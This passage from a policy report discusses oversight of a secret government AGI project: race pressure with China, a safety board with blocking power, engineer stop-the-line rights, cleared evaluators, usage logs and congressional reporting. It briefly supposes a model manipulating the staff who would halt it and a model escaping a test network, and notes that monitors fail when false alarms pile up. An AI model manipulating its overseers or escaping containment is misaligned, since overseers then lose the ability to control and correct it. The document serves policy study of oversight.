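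But a government can replace commercial competition with military competition. In the example, officials who valued a three-month lead over China at more than $10 billion would also refuse to wait. Hadshar and Davidson warn that China might speed up in response to a single American project, and that pausing would be politically harder for a project created to beat China. The Atomic Energy Commission had no commercial rivals in making plutonium for American bombs, yet it still put production first. Companies do sometimes stop, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some training after the 2026 break-ins.

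Some AI staff want the government to slow the AI race without taking over their employers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. If that coordination worked, companies and governments would have less reason to hurry.

### Proposals for oversight inside secret work

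Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to block the AGI project from training a larger model or using it internally, unlike the nuclear weapons safety board, which can only recommend changes. The project's engineers would have to make a documented case for safety before training began, after the first phase of training, before staff used the model, and before anyone gave it more access. If they could not, the project would have to stop.

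The proposal's main drawback is delay. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that pauses would probably be necessary because nobody yet knows how to prove that a very advanced model is safe. The board would also hold a great deal of power. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but fear of falling behind China could still influence what risks the members accept. Vacancies could be just as serious a problem. The nuclear board has one member left, and a president who disliked an AI board could leave its seats empty too. Congress would have to decide whether the project stops or continues when the board lacks enough members.

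Any engineer could also call for an immediate halt to a training run, much as Toyota's assembly workers can stop the production line. A designated colleague would carry out the request, and would be kept away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need senior approval, which would limit how much a saboteur could disrupt. Staff with less urgent concerns could take them to a three-person panel, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. Nuclear regulators use a similar process, but it is unclear whether whistleblower law protects people who use such channels.

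Outside evaluators with security clearances or a special inspector general could supply the expertise that ordinary auditors lack. But few people know both AI and auditing, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR. Experts who joined a secret project would no longer be able to criticize it in public.

Forethought wants the government to keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and have software report suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. The logs would help an investigator reconstruct an accident like the shooting down of Flight 655. They would also be an attractive target for spies, and overseers could learn to ignore the software's reports if too many were false alarms. Forethought admits that some of its proposals may slow the government's adoption of AI.

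Deeks proposes that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI and require reports on it, as it does for covert action. Patel points out that those reports concern separate events, while a military AI system may run continuously. Congress would therefore have to specify which decisions or accidents officials must report. Such a rule could explicitly name a model's escape from a test network, which existing reporting rules do not.

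Delayed disclosure could eventually inform the public. Patel suggests publishing unclassified summaries of agencies' lists of high-impact AI systems and reviewing important court opinions on AI surveillance for release. Officials would black out some details, perhaps too many. A fixed deadline for disclosure would help, because AI models change so quickly. But a rival might learn of a weakness before it had disappeared, so officials would need a way to ask someone outside the program for more time.
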